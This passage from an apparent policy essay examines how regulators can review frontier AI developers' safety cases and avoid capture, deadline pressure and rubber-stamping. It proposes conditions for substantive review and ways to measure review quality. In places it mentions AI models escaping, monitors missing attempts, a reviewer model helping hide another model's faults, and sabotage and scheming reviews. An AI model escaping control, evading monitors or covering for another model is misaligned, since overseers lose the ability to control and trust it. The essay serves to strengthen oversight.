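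For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency checked a random 20 percent of the readings on surprise visits, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the system mattered more than the honesty of particular audit firms.

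The researchers introduced all these changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. Measuring pollution twice is also much easier than measuring a model's willingness to deceive. But Anthropic chose Accenture and is to pay it directly, an arrangement that looks more like the old system in Gujarat than the new one.

#### Capture and staff movement

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a common explanation, that industry groups have more resources than the general public and a greater interest in influencing the rules. Frontier AI also meets three conditions that, according to the paper, make capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

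Review can turn into ratification without anyone acting in bad faith, because the agency and the developers hire the same people. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. A regulator will therefore hire many people from developers and lose many of its own staff to them.

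Studies in other fields conflict on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively. An examiner can please a future employer by approving its application, whereas a trial lawyer impresses one by winning cases. A safety reviewer's incentives are closer to the trial lawyer's if developers like to hire people who found serious flaws in their work, and closer to the examiner's if they don't.

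*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, a public register of conflicts of interest, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in those companies. These rules would reduce temptation, but they would also make the job less attractive, and CAISI already struggles to compete with private-sector salaries.

#### Deadlines and sunk costs

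Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and has to meet deadlines for reviewing their drugs. If it misses too many, it risks losing some of that money. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth.

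Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.27 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The researchers suspect that officials had too little time at the end to work out warnings and plans for managing risks. The study was observational, so these drugs may have differed in other ways, and the researchers accept that deadlines could still do more good than harm by speeding up treatment. But the pattern is a reason to worry about rules like the one in the American AI Security Act, which lets a developer proceed if the NSA misses its deadline.

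Money already spent adds to the pressure. It shouldn't affect a decision, since refusing won't bring it back, but people find it hard to ignore. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, theatregoers who paid full price for a season ticket went to more plays over the following months than those who were randomly given a discount. A reviewer who first sees a model after an expensive training run might also feel that refusing would be a waste.

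#### Political pressure

In a 2005 paper, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer compared inspections at 63 privately run American nuclear plants with the political spending of their parent companies. The biggest spenders complied less well with the rules, yet the regulator monitored them less. Gordon and Hafer argue that political spending shows a company's willingness to fight the regulator's decisions. An official reviewing an AI developer's safety case might also prefer to look less closely if they expect that rejecting it would lead to a call from the White House.

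Politics can also produce refusals, and the Fable order raised the suspicion that it had done so. In May 2026, a month before the order, Hatheway warned that a review scheme designed with the companies under review would not be independent.

#### AI tools from the companies under review

A reviewer with too few staff will be tempted to have AI models read the safety cases, and the strongest models come from the developers it reviews. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, tested in *Tampered ML* whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment. They took experiments from published machine learning papers, made a copy of each with one subtle flaw, and asked models to choose the sounder design.

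Anthropic's Opus 5 picked the original design in 77.9 percent of 1,858 pairs, where a pair counted only if the model chose correctly in both orders. The older Opus 4.6 scored about 43 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by removing pairs that models solved easily. They estimated from human checks that about 14 percent of the pairs were invalid.

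The kinds of mistakes the models made are more troubling than their scores. Models tended to favour flawed designs that looked specific, transparent or conventional. One model credited a design for openly describing an information leak, although the leak was the flaw. A developer's safety case will often be specific, open about its limits and full of standard methods, so it might earn the same undeserved credit.

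If the reviewer uses a model from the same developer, that model may share blind spots with the one under review, or even help hide its faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also describes a slower danger, in which an organisation relies so heavily on AI that its safety defences weaken. A reviewer can reduce these risks by using models from several developers and having people check a sample of the results.

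### Nine conditions for substantive review

The table lists conditions that would counter these kinds of drift, each with a case that shows why it matters.

| Condition | What it does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Own testing | Reveals flaws that the file leaves out | The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's tests |
| Expert staff | Lets the reviewer recognise a flaw when it sees one | METR noticed that Anthropic's staff survey offered no answer below "<50% chance" |
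| Secure funding | Lets the reviewer refuse without losing income | EDF could not stop paying ONR after an unwelcome finding |
| Published standard | Tells both sides what is enough | Nobody had agreed how serious a bypass of Fable's safeguards had to be |
| Burden on the developer | Makes missing evidence count against going ahead | EDF had to do more analysis before ONR would accept its new limits |
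| Hold point before the costly or dangerous step | Gives the reviewer time to act | Under the EU's Code, the Model Report can arrive on the day of release |
| Written reasons | Expose gaps in a decision | NHTSA's statement did not discuss requiring airbags |
| Protected dissent | Brings out what insiders know | Boeing employees knew of a bad simulator test, but apparently did not tell the FAA |
| Appeal | Lets someone else correct the reviewer | Insurers got the courts to reopen the decision on airbags |

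A law could have all nine on paper and still fail. In Gujarat, auditors needed technical qualifications and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports, but the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

#### Conditions that can replace each other

A regulator with a small budget can make up for some missing conditions. The power to delay approval can replace a lot of testing, as it did at Hunterston, but only if the developer bears the burden of proof and cannot proceed by default when a deadline passes.

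Private testers might replace part of a government laboratory if they are assigned to developers at random and their work is checked without warning. A regulator could pay them from a common fund and repeat a fifth of their tests itself. California has taken a small step in this direction. Kalkar and colleagues report that SB 813, which the state passed in September 2026, lets evaluators earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise and independence. The law does not require developers to hire these evaluators.

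Protecting employees who dissent can save a reviewer weeks of searching, since one engineer may already know which test went badly. Expertise is harder to replace, although not everyone on a review team needs experience with safety cases. Some of the six people who reviewed DeepMind's case had never worked on one, but all had strong scientific and technical backgrounds.

Publication can only partly replace the power to stop a developer. METR's reports may embarrass Anthropic into acting differently next time, but that helps little if the first mistake does irreversible harm.

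#### Conditions that conflict

The most difficult conflict is between closeness and independence. METR's six employees inside Anthropic can learn things that no outsider could, but people who share an office with engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors can't remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating auditors is not enough by itself; Gujarat already barred audit firms from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row. A regulator could have embedded staff collect the evidence and a separate team, which never works at the developer, make the decision.

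If a standard is published, developers may aim for results that only just meet it, like the false readings in Gujarat. A regulator could publish the standard but keep some of the tests secret. Secrecy conflicts with giving written reasons, but the regulator can leave confidential details out of the reasons and give them to whoever hears an appeal.

If only the developer can appeal, reviewers can become more cautious about refusing than about approving, because they may soon have to defend a refusal in court but will have to defend an approval only if something goes wrong. In State Farm, by contrast, the insurers could challenge a decision that suited the carmakers. An AI law could provide for an advocate with access to the confidential evidence and the right to challenge approvals.

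### Why a high approval rate proves little

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. In 2025 it approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, which makes it look like a rubber stamp.

But the government has to submit a proposed version at least a week before it wants a matter heard, and many proposals change in the meantime. The Justice Department reports on 257 proposed applications, including those for physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so about 39 percent were modified or denied at least in part. These figures include applications the government withdrew after learning the court would not grant them as submitted.

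Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, had explained this to senators when press reports put the approval rate above 99 percent. He wrote that 24.4 percent of matters over three months had changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions. He admitted that what counted as a substantial change could be "a judgment call".

An AI regulator's approval rate could hide repairs and withdrawals in the same way.

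Frequent changes don't prove that a review is thorough, either. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) examined 29 applications that the surveillance court had approved between 2015 and 2019, and found breaches of the FBI's accuracy procedures in all of them. The department then reported 209 errors to the court, four of which it considered material. Lawfare described most of the mistakes as technical and noted that none had affected a decision. Still, the court usually hears only from the government, so its judges can question an application closely without learning that the file behind it doesn't support a claim.

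### Better measures of review

A regulator could start by counting how often its reviews change what a developer does. A repaired sandbox, a new test or a cancelled run should count for much more than a rewritten paragraph. By this measure, METR's sabotage review of Opus 4.6 achieved little, because Anthropic revised its report after the model was already on sale. Developers could inflate the count by leaving easy mistakes for the reviewer to find, so someone other than the reviewer should judge which changes mattered.

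Planting flaws would test reviewers more directly. An independent team could insert a serious flaw into some of a set of real safety cases and give the whole set to reviewers without telling them which cases were changed. The share of planted flaws they found would estimate the first number in the simple model. The share of unchanged cases they rejected would give some idea of how often they delay sound decisions, though an unchanged case may have real flaws.

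The planted flaws must not be detectable from their wording alone. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an early test in which the researchers inserted sentences that named the flaw. Their detector searched for those phrases and scored 100 percent. The researchers then switched to deleting the supporting evidence or describing a bad method in ordinary prose.

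The planted flaws should also vary in size, because a regulator that planted only large ones would overestimate how well its reviewers find flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor could question medical prediction models but not see inside them. In all three runs, it found that the researchers had reversed the effect of age on the risk of death in one model. It missed a weaker reversal, involving a visual and spatial disorder, all three times, although a simpler audit script found it.

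It would also need many flaws to measure the detection rate precisely. If reviewers found 12 of 20 flaws, their detection rate would be 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 81 percent. Using 80 flaws would roughly halve the width of that interval.

Finally, a regulator can track the approvals it later regrets. Disasters are too rare to be a useful measure, but Carpenter and colleagues could study drug reviews using withdrawals and new warnings, which are more common. An AI regulator could record each approved run in which a model later escaped, the monitor missed an attempt or one of the safety case's assumptions failed. A bad outcome doesn't prove the approval was unreasonable. Refusals the regulator should regret are much harder to identify, because nobody learns what a model would have done if its run had gone ahead.

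The number of regretted approvals also depends on how thoroughly the regulator investigates. A regulator that checked Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026 would have missed the January break-in, which Anthropic did not discover until August.
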